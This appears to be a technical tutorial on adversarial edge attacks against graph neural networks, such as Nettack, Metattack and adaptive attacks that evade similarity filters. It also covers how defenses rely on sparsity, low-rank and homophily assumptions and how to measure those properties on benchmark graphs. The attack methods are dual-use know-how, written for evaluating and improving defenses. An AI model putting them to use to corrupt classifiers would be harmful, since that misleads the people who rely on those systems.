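# Sparsity, low-rank and homophily assumptions in defenses for graph neural networks, and when they fail

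## How changed edges mislead a graph neural network, and what defenses assume

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers, users or web pages, using each node's features and those of nearby nodes. Since 2018, researchers have shown that adding or removing a few edges can make a GNN misclassify a chosen node or a large share of all nodes. Many of the defenses that followed try to undo the damage by assuming that an untampered graph has few edges, a low-rank adjacency matrix, and neighbours that resemble each other. Such a defense can only work if the original graph fits its assumption and the attacker's added edges violate it.

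### Node classification and the GCN

The usual test case is a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses Cora, among other datasets. Cora has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has a list of which of 1,433 words occur in it and belongs to one of seven subject classes. The model receives all the papers and links, but the labels of only 20 papers per class, and has to predict the remaining labels.

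The adjacency matrix $A$ records the links, with a 1 where a citation joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $X$ holds the word lists, one row per paper. The two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, which is still the usual undefended baseline, computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

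Adding the identity matrix $I$ makes every node a neighbour of itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees after that addition. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours'. The weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, so a neighbour with few links gets more weight than one with many. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are learned weight matrices, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns each row into class probabilities. The model applies $\hat A$ twice, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node.

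A small example shows the weakness. A classifier counts the neural-network words and learning-theory words in each paper. It averages a paper's counts with its neighbours' and predicts the topic with the larger average. Paper $t$ has counts (2, 1), and its two neighbours have (3, 1) and (1, 1). The average is (2, 1), so the classifier correctly labels $t$ a neural-network paper. If an attacker adds an edge from $t$ to a theory paper with counts (0, 5), the average becomes (1.5, 2) and the prediction changes to theory, although the words in $t$ are the same. If the attacker had instead deleted one neural-network word from $t$, the average would have been about (1.67, 1) and the prediction would not have changed.

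The real GCN has unequal weights and a second round of averaging, but the same mechanism applies. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain the strength of edge attacks this way: changing one edge shifts every feature dimension of the average at once, while changing one feature shifts a single dimension, which the other neighbours can easily mask. They also found that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. In the toy example, if $t$ had nine neighbours and the ten papers together averaged (2, 1), the same edge would only move the average to about (1.82, 1.36).

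### Poisoning, evasion and budgets

An evasion attack changes edges after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while a poisoning attack changes edges before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that poisoning is the realistic case for tasks like classifying nodes in Cora, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training.

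Either way, the attacker has a budget $\Delta$, the number of edges they may add or remove. This means $\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where the norm counts changed entries and each undirected edge takes up two of them. A targeted (or local) attack is meant to change the prediction for a single node, typically with a handful of edges or a budget proportional to the node's degree. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy on the whole test set, and its budget is usually given as a percentage of all edges. On Cora, a 5% budget is about 270 edges, which the attacker can choose from more than 3.6 million pairs of nodes. Exhaustive search is infeasible, so practical attacks are approximations, and most defenses were designed around the output of two of them.

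Nettack, from the 2018 paper by Zügner and colleagues, is targeted. Write $p_k$ for the probability that the model gives the target node of belonging to class $k$, and $y$ for the node's original class. Nettack looks for the altered graph that maximises

$$\ln \frac{\max_{k \neq y}\, p_k}{p_y},$$

the gap in log-probability between the best wrong class and the original one, after the model has retrained on the altered graph. That problem is intractable as it stands, so Nettack works on a stand-in model (a surrogate): the GCN without its ReLU, which collapses to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$. The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph, scores each permitted flip of an edge or a feature by the gap it would produce, makes the best flip, and repeats until the budget runs out. The flips may involve the target directly, or only other nodes that influence it. Two conditions keep the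 changes inconspicuous. The degree distribution has to pass a strict statistical comparison with the original, and any feature added to a node has to be one that plausibly co-occurs with those it already had. Neither condition asks whether the target resembles its new neighbours, or what the new edges do to the rank of $A$. That gap is more or less where the defenses came in. As for effectiveness, Wu and colleagues ran Nettack on 40 nodes of the citation network Cora-ML, and the retrained GCN got 2.5% of them right. Researchers still use the attack as a yardstick: *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) has it among the attacks it compares.

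*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that directly addresses a nested problem: choose the graph on which the model, once trained, performs worst. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix $A$ as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the whole training run of a surrogate model. This gives an estimate, for every pair of nodes, of how the loss after training would change if that entry of $A$ changed. The attack reverses the sign of the estimate for pairs that already have an edge, so that insertions and deletions can be ranked together. It then flips the top-ranked pair, recomputes the estimates and repeats. Because the attacker does not know the test labels, the loss uses either the training labels or a model's predicted labels for the remaining nodes. In experiments reported in *Graph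 Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020), Metattack with predicted labels reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.5% to 76.6% at a 5% budget and to 47.5% at 25%.

Both attacks use a surrogate model to choose which edges to change, and the evaluator then gives the altered graph to the model being tested. As published, neither attack accounts for a defense.

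### Where the three assumptions came from

Wu and colleagues compared several attacks, including Nettack, and found that all of them tended to add edges rather than remove them, and to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. They measured how alike two papers were by Jaccard similarity, the number of words the papers share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. When Nettack attacked node 200 of Cora-ML, which had three neighbours, it removed the edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that had no words in common with node 200. The difference was small, since even the neighbour it disconnected shared only about one word in nine with the target. Defenses based on these findings assume that neighbours in an untampered graph have similar features and usually similar labels too (homophily). GCN-Jaccard therefore deletes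 edges between dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard filters or down-weights them inside the network.

The low-rank assumption goes back to Entezari and colleagues (2020). Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each with a singular value that measures its strength, and the rank is the number of components whose singular value is not zero. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), reports that Entezari and colleagues observed that Nettack mainly changes the weak components, and that keeping only the ten strongest was enough to resist it. Their defense, GCN-SVD, therefore replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation. The intuition is that if nodes form communities, a few broad patterns account for most of the edges, and an edge between communities fits none of these patterns.

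Jin, Ma and colleagues combined the low-rank and homophily assumptions and added sparsity, the assumption that each node links to only a few others. Their evidence came from Metattack rather than Nettack. The attack enlarged the singular values and quickly raised the rank, and removing the adversarial edges lowered the rank faster than removing normal ones. The attack also tended to join nodes with very different features. Their defense, Pro-GNN, learns a cleaned adjacency matrix under all three assumptions while it trains the classifier. The case for sparsity rests on attackers' tendency to add edges. The survey reports that at a 25% budget on Cora's largest connected component, Metattack inserted 981 edges and removed 287. That only raises the total from 5,069 edges to 5,763, in a matrix that is almost entirely zeros before and after the attack. Sparsity therefore looks like the weakest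 of the three assumptions for telling a clean graph from an attacked one.

This evidence comes from particular attacks on a handful of benchmark graphs, mostly citation networks. It does not establish that an effective attack must join dissimilar nodes or raise the rank, or that graphs in general have low rank and connect similar nodes before an attack.

### Two ways an assumption can fail

A defense's assumption can fail because the clean graph never had the assumed property. Kipf and Welling warned in 2016 that edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity". In a trading network, for instance, buyers link to sellers, so edges normally join unlike nodes. A defense that removes or weakens such edges destroys information even when no one has attacked the graph. *GARNET* (2022), a paper on a reduced-rank defense, compared defenses on heterophilous graphs, where edges join nodes of the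 same class less often than random wiring would. The defenses were applied to GPRGNN, a GNN that can adapt its averaging to such graphs. Every existing defense in the comparison failed to protect GPRGNN, and they lowered its accuracy by a large margin.

An assumption can also fail because the attacker's edges have the assumed property too, even if the clean graph fits it perfectly. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes a recurring pattern in which designers find a property that separates clean from adversarial edges, often by studying a single attack, and then build a filter on it. An attacker who knows this can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter. If the filter keeps edges between papers with at least one word in common, the attacker picks theory papers that share one word with the target. *GARNET* reports a similar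 failure on Cora, whose citation links suit low-rank defenses about as well as any graph's do. Under LowBlow, an attack that acts on the strong, low-rank components, all the earlier low-rank defenses did worse than GPRGNN with no defense.

A defense can fail because the graph lacks the property it assumes or because an attacker imitates that property. These failures need separate checks, since a defense can pass either check and fail the other. Measuring the graph can reveal that it lacks the property, although the available graph may already be poisoned. Testing the defense against imitation requires an adaptive attack, which is made with knowledge of the defense, because measurements of the clean graph can't show how the defense handles such an attacker.

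### The floor: a classifier that ignores the edges

Someone who distrusts the edges can ignore them and use a features-only classifier, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It predicts each node's class from that node's own features, so changes to the edges can't harm it, but it also loses any useful information in the graph. On an untampered graph, *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 55.9% accuracy for a two-layer features-only network and 79.8% for a two-layer GCN.

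Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack could make GNNs less accurate than a baseline that ignores all relational information, and results from Jin, Ma and colleagues show roughly how large an attack budget this takes. Their features-only model scored 62.1% on Cora at every budget, because the attack changes only edges. The GCN fell below that score between budgets of 15% and 20%. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the features-only model scored 84.1%, and the GCN was already below that at a budget of 5%.

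Defenses also have to outperform a model that ignores the graph, and comparing them only with an attacked GCN doesn't show whether they do. On Cora with a 25% attack budget, GCN-SVD reached 52.1% accuracy and GCN-Jaccard 60.8%. Both beat the GCN's 47.5% but did worse than the model that ignores the graph. Of the three defenses, only Pro-GNN, at 69.7%, beat that model. The five models ranked in the same order on Citeseer and Pubmed.

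The accuracy a defense can save also depends on the gap between this features-only floor and a GCN on the clean graph. On Cora the gap was about 21 points. On Pubmed it was 3 points, so even a perfect defense would have helped very little. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features, the features-only model reached only 51.8%, barely above chance, so a classifier has to rely on the edges even if they have been tampered with.

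## Measuring whether neighbours share labels and features

How much a GNN can outperform a model that uses only node features depends on how the graph's edges relate to the labels, and the potential benefit of a similarity-based defense depends on how the edges relate to the features. These two relationships are measured separately, and the most common score for the relationship between edges and labels is misleading when classes differ in size.

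### Edge, node and adjusted homophily

Edge homophily, also called the homophily ratio, is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h = \frac{|\{\{u,v\}\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_v$ is the class of node $v$. Node homophily takes this share around each node separately and then averages over the $n$ nodes:

$$h_{\text{node}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\frac{|\{u\in N(v): y_u=y_v\}|}{d(v)},$$

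where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $d(v)$ is their number. A hub with a thousand links counts a thousand times in $h$ and once in $h_{\text{node}}$. The two are usually close, but not always. For a network of Twitter users, with labels for whether they post hateful messages, Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, report an $h$ of 0.78 and a node homophily of 0.67.

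Both scores depend heavily on class sizes. Suppose 90% of nodes belong to class A and 10% to class B, both classes have the same average degree, and the edges are random. Then $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of edges join two A nodes and $0.1^2 = 1\%$ join two B nodes, so the expected $h$ is 0.82, close to that of Cora (0.804), the standard example of a homophilous graph. Yet the edges carry no information about the labels, because 90% of any node's neighbours are in class A whatever its own class.

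Adjusted homophily subtracts what class sizes and degrees would produce by themselves. Write $D_k$ for the total degree of the nodes in class $k$. A graph with $|E|$ edges has $2|E|$ edge ends, and class $k$ holds a share $D_k/2|E|$ of them. If someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random, each node would keep its degree, and both ends of an edge would land in class $k$ with probability close to $(D_k/2|E|)^2$. Summing over classes gives the baseline:

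$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - \sum_k (D_k/2|E|)^2}{1-\sum_k (D_k/2|E|)^2}.$$

The result is 1 when every edge joins nodes of the same class and about 0 when edges are independent of the labels. In the 90:10 example it is $(0.82-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0$.

This happens in real benchmarks too. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) introduced two examples, Minesweeper and Questions. Minesweeper is a grid of 10,000 cells with mines in a random 20% of them. Its $h$ is 0.68, exactly the $0.8^2+0.2^2$ expected from class sizes alone, and its adjusted homophily is 0.01. Questions is a network of users of a question-answering site, 97% of whom belong to one class. Its $h$ is 0.84 and its adjusted homophily is 0.02. The $h$ expected from class sizes alone is 0.94, so anyone who corrected only for them would conclude that users avoid their own class.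 The published values imply that the 3% minority holds about 9% of the edge ends, and accounting for those degrees lowers the expected $h$ to almost the observed value.

Adjusted homophily has faults of its own. It has no fixed minimum: Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, point out that a triangle whose nodes all have different labels scores −0.50, while a fully connected graph of four differently labelled nodes scores −0.33. At low values it can also move the wrong way. Take a graph with one edge inside class 3 and one edge between classes 2 and 3, which scores −0.33. Adding an edge between a node of class 0 and a node of class 1 raises the score to 0, although the new edge joins unlike nodes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a replacement, unbiased homophily:

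$$h_{\text{unb}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\sqrt{c_{ii}c_{jj}}-c_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{i<j}\left(\sqrt{c_{ii}c_{jj}}+c_{ij}\right)},$$

where $c_{ii}$ is the share of edges inside class $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is half the share between classes $i$ and $j$. It runs from −1 to 1, is 0 for random wiring, and avoids both faults except when at most one class has any internal edges. It works only for undirected graphs. For directed graphs they prove that no measure can have all the properties they want.

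Edge and adjusted homophily ranked the two graphs in the same order for only 73% of 1,000 pairs of molecular graphs, so the choice of measure matters. Adjusted homophily is still commonly used to compare datasets, as in *ASEHybrid* (2026), and is a reasonable default for that purpose. Plain $h$ is safer for comparing one graph before and after an attack or a cleaning step, because the classes stay the same and adding an edge between classes always lowers $h$.

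### Values for five test graphs

Robustness papers tend to reuse a few graphs. The $h$ values below come from *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022). The chance level is one divided by the number of classes, the expected $h$ for random wiring if the classes are balanced. Platonov and colleagues (2022) computed the adjusted values on the full graphs, whereas Zhu and colleagues used smaller versions of Cora, Citeseer and Snap Patents.

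| Graph | Nodes | Classes | $h$ | Chance level | $h_{\text{adj}}$, full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 6 | 0.736 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.50 | no value |
| Snap Patents | 4,562 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Cora and Pubmed have almost the same $h$, but Pubmed's is weaker evidence of homophily because nodes share a class by chance more often with its three classes than with Cora's seven. About 990 of Cora's 5,069 edges join papers of different classes, while an attacker with a 5% budget can add about 250. Deleting every cross-class edge, even with perfect knowledge of the labels, would therefore remove about four original edges for each adversarial one.

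FB100 often appears under the heading of heterophilous graphs, and this invites a misreading. If its two classes really were opposites, $h$ would be close to 0 and a neighbour's label would give away a node's own label: just pick the other one. At 0.531, a neighbour's label improves a coin toss by about three percentage points. Label informativeness, which Platonov and colleagues introduced in 2022, captures the difference. It measures how much a neighbour's label reduces the uncertainty about a node's label,

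$$\mathrm{LI} = \frac{I(y_u;y_v)}{H(y_u)},$$

where $(u,v)$ is a random edge, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. With two equally represented classes this is $1 + h\log_2 h + (1-h)\log_2(1-h)$. It comes to 0.71 at $h=0.05$ and also at $h=0.95$, but only 0.003 at $h=0.531$. FB100's edges are close to uninformative about the labels, so there is no reversed pattern for a model to learn.

Snap Patents is also less heterophilous than its reputation suggests. The full graph of 2.9 million patents has an $h$ of 0.22 and an adjusted homophily of 0.00, the level expected by chance. Only the sample used by Zhu and colleagues, who followed links outward from node to node and kept 20% of the neighbours at each step, falls below chance. If the sample's classes are balanced, its adjusted homophily is about −0.08. Roman-empire is a better example of a graph where neighbours usually have different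 labels but are still informative. Its nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and its classes are their grammatical roles. Its $h$ is 0.05, and its label informativeness of 0.11 is the highest of any heterophilous graph in the 2022 comparison.

### Features are what a defense can see

A typical defense can't compute any of these scores, because most of the graph's labels are unknown. GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN rely instead on feature smoothness (the similarity of neighbours' features), which a high $h$ doesn't guarantee.

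Neighbours can share features but not labels, or the reverse. In a dating network where the label is gender, most edges join different labels, but the couples may well share an age group, a town and several interests. A defense that deletes edges between dissimilar people could work there even with $h$ near 0. In Minesweeper, the labels are random, so adjusted homophily is about 0, but neighbours tend to have similar features. The features are the counts of mines around each cell (visible for half the cells), and two adjacent cells share up to four of their eight neighbours. In a citation network where papers on one subject cite each other across several languages, neighbours would share labels but not words.

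The usual measure for real-valued features is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x_u,x_v) = \frac{x_u^\top x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|},$$

and for word lists Jaccard similarity does the same job. An average over the edges means little without a comparison. Neighbouring papers can have very little vocabulary in common and still be more alike than two papers picked at random. To find out:

1. Compute the similarity for every edge.
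2. Draw an equal number of unconnected pairs, choosing nodes in proportion to their degree. This gives hubs the same weight in both groups, as the baseline of adjusted homophily does.
3. Compare the two distributions. A useful single number is the probability that a random edge has a higher similarity than a random pair, counting ties as half. At 0.5 the features can't separate them.
4. Find the share of each group that falls below the defense's cut-off.

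Step 4 matters most for choosing a defense. Suppose 10% of the edges and 60% of random node pairs have no words in common, and the defense deletes edges without a shared word. It would delete 10% of the edges in an untampered graph. It would remove about 60% of adversarial edges if the attacker chose them at random, more if the attacker preferred dissimilar nodes, and none if the attacker only connected nodes that share a word.

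Comparing linked nodes with random pairs shows whether the clean graph is smooth, but not whether a particular attack adds dissimilar edges. Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, compared the original edges of Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles, with those added by the Metattack and MinMax attacks. The cosine similarities of the two sets had nearly the same distribution, so no cut-off would have separated them. When they replaced each node's features with the sum of its neighbours' features, nodes joined by added edges were clearly less similar than those joined by original edges. After five or ten rounds of this aggregation, the difference disappeared. Two linked nodes can therefore have similar features but very different neighbours, although Chameleon is a poor graph for establishing this, for reasons given below.

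### Nodes that differ from the average

An $h$ of 0.8 could mean that 80% of every node's neighbours share its class, or that most nodes have only same-class neighbours and a minority have none. A defense that removes edges between unlike nodes would delete some of each node's edges in the first graph but isolate the minority in the second.

The local homophily ratio $h_t$ is the share of node $t$'s neighbours that belong to its class. Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, sorted test nodes into four ranges of $h_t$ and compared GNNs with an MLP, which uses only node features, in each range. On Cora and on Coauthor-CS, a network of co-authors, the GNNs' advantage in F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false positives against misses) fell by nearly 0.6 from the nodes whose $h_t$ was typical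 of the graph to those whose $h_t$ was least typical. On the least typical nodes, every GNN did worse than the MLP, even though the graphs had not been attacked and the MLP scores well below GNNs on Cora as a whole.

Their theory explains the pattern in a simple case. They take two classes, nodes of equal degree $d$, features that lean towards the correct class, and a one-layer linear GNN that adds each node's features to its neighbours'. For a node of the first class, the two class scores come out as

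$$(1,0) + b\,(h_t-h)\,(1,-1), \qquad b=\frac{d}{1+d(2h-1)}.$$

On a homophilous graph, $b$ is positive, and the first score drops below the second when $h_t < \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$. The global $h$ cancels out, leaving a majority vote in which the node counts as one of its own supporters. When $h$ is low enough to make $b$ negative, the rule reverses, and the model misclassifies nodes with too many similar neighbours.

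The vote also roughly shows how well each node is protected. If a node has ten neighbours and eight share its class, it has nine votes against two, counting its own vote, and an attacker who leaves the weights alone needs eight new edges to other-class nodes to change the result. If only five neighbours share its class, the count is six against five and two edges are enough. Both nodes can occur in graphs with the same $h$. These counts are only illustrative, because a real GCN has two layers and unequal weights, but they are a good reason to plot $h_t$ as a histogram instead of reporting an average. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (Gong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also lists a version that covers all nodes within $k$ steps, and $k=2$ matches what a two-layer GCN sees. Where labels are missing, each node's average feature similarity to its neighbours can be used instead,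 provided that features and labels agree on the nodes where both are known.

### Few labels, or a graph that may already be poisoned

An edge can be counted towards $h$ only if both of its endpoints are labelled. On Cora, the usual 140 labelled papers are about 5% of the total, and roughly 0.27% of the edges, or about 14, connect two of them. If the true value of $h$ is 0.8, an estimate from 14 edges has a margin of error of about ±0.2, and probably more, since the edges are not independent. A 10% training set and a 10% validation set together label 20% of the nodes, which gives about 200 usable edges and reduces the margin to roughly ±0.06.

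A handful of edges can still be enough to test whether neighbours share labels more often than chance would produce. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a review of measures, describes a test that shuffles the labels over the fixed graph many times and checks how unusual the real number of matching edges is. With seven balanced classes, shuffled labels would match on about 2 of 14 edges, while an $h$ of 0.8 would produce about 11 matches. Eleven matches would rule out chance, even if the value of $h$ remained uncertain.

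One can also fill in the missing labels with a classifier's predictions, but the two obvious choices, a GCN and an MLP, both bias $h$. A GCN averages over neighbours, which makes their predictions more alike and inflates $h$. Edge changes don't affect an MLP's predictions, but its mistakes move $h$ towards chance. Suppose an MLP is right on 62.1% of Cora's papers, the features-only score that Jin and colleagues obtained, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other classes. Two papers of the same class then get matching predictions 41% of the time, and two papers of different classes 10% of the time. The measured $h$ for Cora would be 0.35 instead of 0.80. Anyone who knows the error rate can reverse this calculation, but only approximately, because neighbours with similar features are likely to share mistakes.

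If a graph may have been poisoned, the edges used to measure $h$ are themselves in doubt. Even if all of Metattack's 981 insertions on Cora at a 25% budget joined nodes of different classes, and all of its 287 removals separated nodes of the same class, $h$ would fall only from 0.80 to 0.66, still far above the chance level of 0.14. An analyst who sees 0.66 can't tell an attacked graph from a naturally less homophilous one. If they know only that at most 1,268 edges changed, the clean value could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.84. On a homophilous graph, the clean value is more likely to be above the observed one, because effective attacks there lower $h$. This isn't true of every graph, since attacks raised $h$ in Zhu and Ai's experiments on Squirrel, another Wikipedia network.

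Targeted attacks are even harder to see in an average. Eight new edges would lower Cora's $h$ by about 0.001, but they would lower the $h_t$ of the ten-neighbour node above from 0.80 to 0.44. Detecting a sharp change in one neighbourhood requires something to compare it to, such as an older copy of the graph or a hand-checked sample of edges. When such a source exists, it is a better basis than the current graph for estimating both homophily and feature smoothness.

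### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

Much of the evidence about unlike neighbours comes from the Chameleon and Squirrel datasets. In both, nodes are English Wikipedia articles, edges are links between them, and features record which nouns each article contains. The original task was to predict an article's average monthly traffic, and researchers later grouped the traffic figures into five classes.

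In 2023 Platonov and colleagues noticed that many nodes had exactly the same traffic and exactly the same neighbours. One group in Chameleon has 92 nodes, all with a traffic figure of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Articles can share neighbours by coincidence, but hardly a traffic figure on a scale that runs to 850,000 as well. The duplicates have only outgoing links. For almost every group there is one further node with the same traffic, the same outgoing links and some incoming ones, and the researchers suspect that this is the real article. They removed the rest and retrained a range of models:

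| | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5,201 | 2,277 |
| Duplicates | 2,978 | 1,387 |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on duplicates | 51.7% | 74.9% |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on other nodes | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| FSGNN accuracy, before and after removal | 68.9%, 35.9% | 77.9%, 40.6% |
| GCN accuracy, before and after removal | 39.1%, 39.5% | 50.2%, 40.9% |
| Features-only accuracy after removal | 36.6% | 36.7% |

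Copies from the same group end up in both the training set and the test set. A model can therefore label a test node by recognising its list of neighbours, without learning how links relate to traffic. FSGNN, a model for heterophilous graphs, ranked first of 17 models on both original datasets, but tenth and fourth after the copies were removed.

The copies cause several problems for robustness results. Part of the clean accuracy comes from recognising copies, and an attacker who adds one edge to a copy spoils the match. The drop in accuracy then looks like damage to the model's use of the graph, and a defense that restores the match looks robust. Each group of copies also repeats the same links dozens of times, which distorts $h$ and any comparison of features or neighbourhoods along the edges, including the one by Zhu and Ai. Identical rows also lower the rank of the adjacency matrix, which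 makes the graph seem to suit a low-rank defense better than it should.

After the removal, the GCN beats the features-only network by only about 3 points on Squirrel and 4 on Chameleon, so a defense of the graph structure has little accuracy to protect. The Chameleon gap is about one standard deviation between random splits. Robustness claims based on the original versions of these two graphs need to be retested on the filtered versions, alongside a features-only model. The small web-page graphs Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, which are often used with them, are not adequate substitutes because they have 183 to 251 nodes each, and one class in Texas consists of a single page.

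## Measuring whether a graph is sparse and low-rank

Checking whether a graph is sparse and low-rank requires only the adjacency matrix, not labels or features. Sparsity is easy to measure, but low rank is harder because the term has several meanings, and a graph can have low rank in one sense and nearly full rank in another. The two properties also tend to conflict. A graph whose nodes have few neighbours is hard to approximate with a low-rank matrix unless most of its edges connect to a few hubs.

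### Density and average degree

Density is the share of possible edges that exist. For an undirected graph with $n$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, density and average degree are

$$\text{density} = \frac{2|E|}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{2|E|}{n}.$$

The node and edge counts published by Zhu and colleagues and, for Polblogs, by Jin and colleagues give these values:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Density |
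|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | 0.16% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 0.16% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 0.02% |
| Snap Patents (sample) | 4,562 | 12,103 | 5.3 | 0.12% |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | 2.2% |
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 77.5 | 3.8% |

Cora is about seven times as dense as Pubmed, although the average paper has just over four links in both, because Pubmed has more papers that each paper could have linked to. Average degree doesn't depend on the size of the graph in this way, and it better indicates how much one adversarial edge can affect an average node. The added edge is one neighbour among five on Cora and one among 78 on FB100. All six matrices are more than 96% zeros, so they all satisfy the assumption that a graph is sparse.

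### Exact rank, captured share and stable rank

The singular value decomposition splits $A$ into components with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The rank of $A$ is the number of nonzero singular values. It is a poor guide to whether a lower-rank matrix could approximate $A$ well, because it counts a component with singular value 0.001 the same as one with singular value 50. For example, if 1,000 nodes all link to each other and to themselves, their adjacency matrix is all ones and has rank 1. Removing the self-loops changes only the diagonal but raises the rank to 1,000.

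A more useful measure is the share of the squared singular values that the top $r$ components capture:

$$s_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, which is $2|E|$ for an adjacency matrix of zeros and ones without self-loops. Computing $s_r$ therefore requires only the $r$ largest singular values. Keeping the corresponding $r$ components gives the closest rank-$r$ matrix in squared error, and that error is a fraction $1-s_r$ of the sum of squared entries. For a defense that keeps 50 components, the relevant value is $s_{50}$.

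The stable rank compares the total with the largest component:

$$\mathrm{srank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{2|E|}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) compares seven "effective ranks", including the stable rank, which is called stable because small changes to a matrix barely change it. No component is stronger than the first, so the share captured by the first $r$ components is $s_r \le r/\mathrm{srank}(A)$. If the stable rank is 500, for example, 50 components capture at most 10% of the total. A low stable rank doesn't guarantee that a few components capture most of the total, because one dominant component can be followed by a long tail of weaker ones that together hold most of it.

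### Why few neighbours mean many components

Suppose every node has exactly $d$ neighbours. The largest singular value is then $d$, and the squared singular values add up to $nd$. The top $r$ components can contribute at most $rd^2$, so

$$s_r \le \frac{r d^2}{n d} = \frac{r d}{n}.$$

With 2,000 nodes, four neighbours each and 50 components, the limit is 10%. A graph made of 400 separate groups of five, with every node linked to all the others in its group, reaches this limit exactly. Its communities are very clear, but communities make a graph low-rank only if they are few and large. Here each group needs its own component, so 50 components cover only 50 of the 400 groups.

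Real graphs have unequal degrees, and hubs loosen the limit. If a hub has $k$ neighbours, $\sigma_1$ is at least $\sqrt{k}$. The extreme case is a star, where every edge joins one hub to another node. A star has rank 2 at any size, and its density approaches zero as it grows. A graph can therefore be both sparse and low-rank if nearly all its edges meet at a few hubs.

For exact rank, the self-loops that a GCN adds close this loophole. Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, use a lemma that holds for any square matrix $M$:

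$$\mathrm{rank}(M) \ge \frac{\left(\sum_i M_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}.$$

For $A+I$ the diagonal sums to $n$ and the squared entries sum to $n+2|E|$, so the rank is at least $n/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average degree. This lower bound is 490 for Cora, 472 for Citeseer and 3,588 for Pubmed, but only 44 for Polblogs and 26 for FB100. The normalised matrix $\hat A$ inside the GCN has the same rank as $A+I$, because scaling rows and columns by positive numbers doesn't change the rank.

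The true values can be far above these minimums. *GARNET* describes a rank of 50 as two orders of magnitude below that of the clean Cora graph. This overstates the gap, since a graph with 2,485 nodes has a rank of at most 2,485, about 50 times as high, but the rank of clean Cora is clearly far above 50.

### Each assumption can hold without the others

The table shows five graphs on 2,000 nodes, divided into two classes of 1,000. None has self-loops.

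| Graph | Density | Exact rank | Stable rank | $s_{50}$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching: each node has one partner, from its own class | 0.05% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Separate groups of five within a class | 0.2% | 2,000 | 500 | 10% | 1 |
| One hub per class, linked to the rest of its class | 0.1% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| Every node linked to all of its own class | 50% | 2,000 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 1 |
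| Complete bipartite: every node linked to all of the other class | 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |

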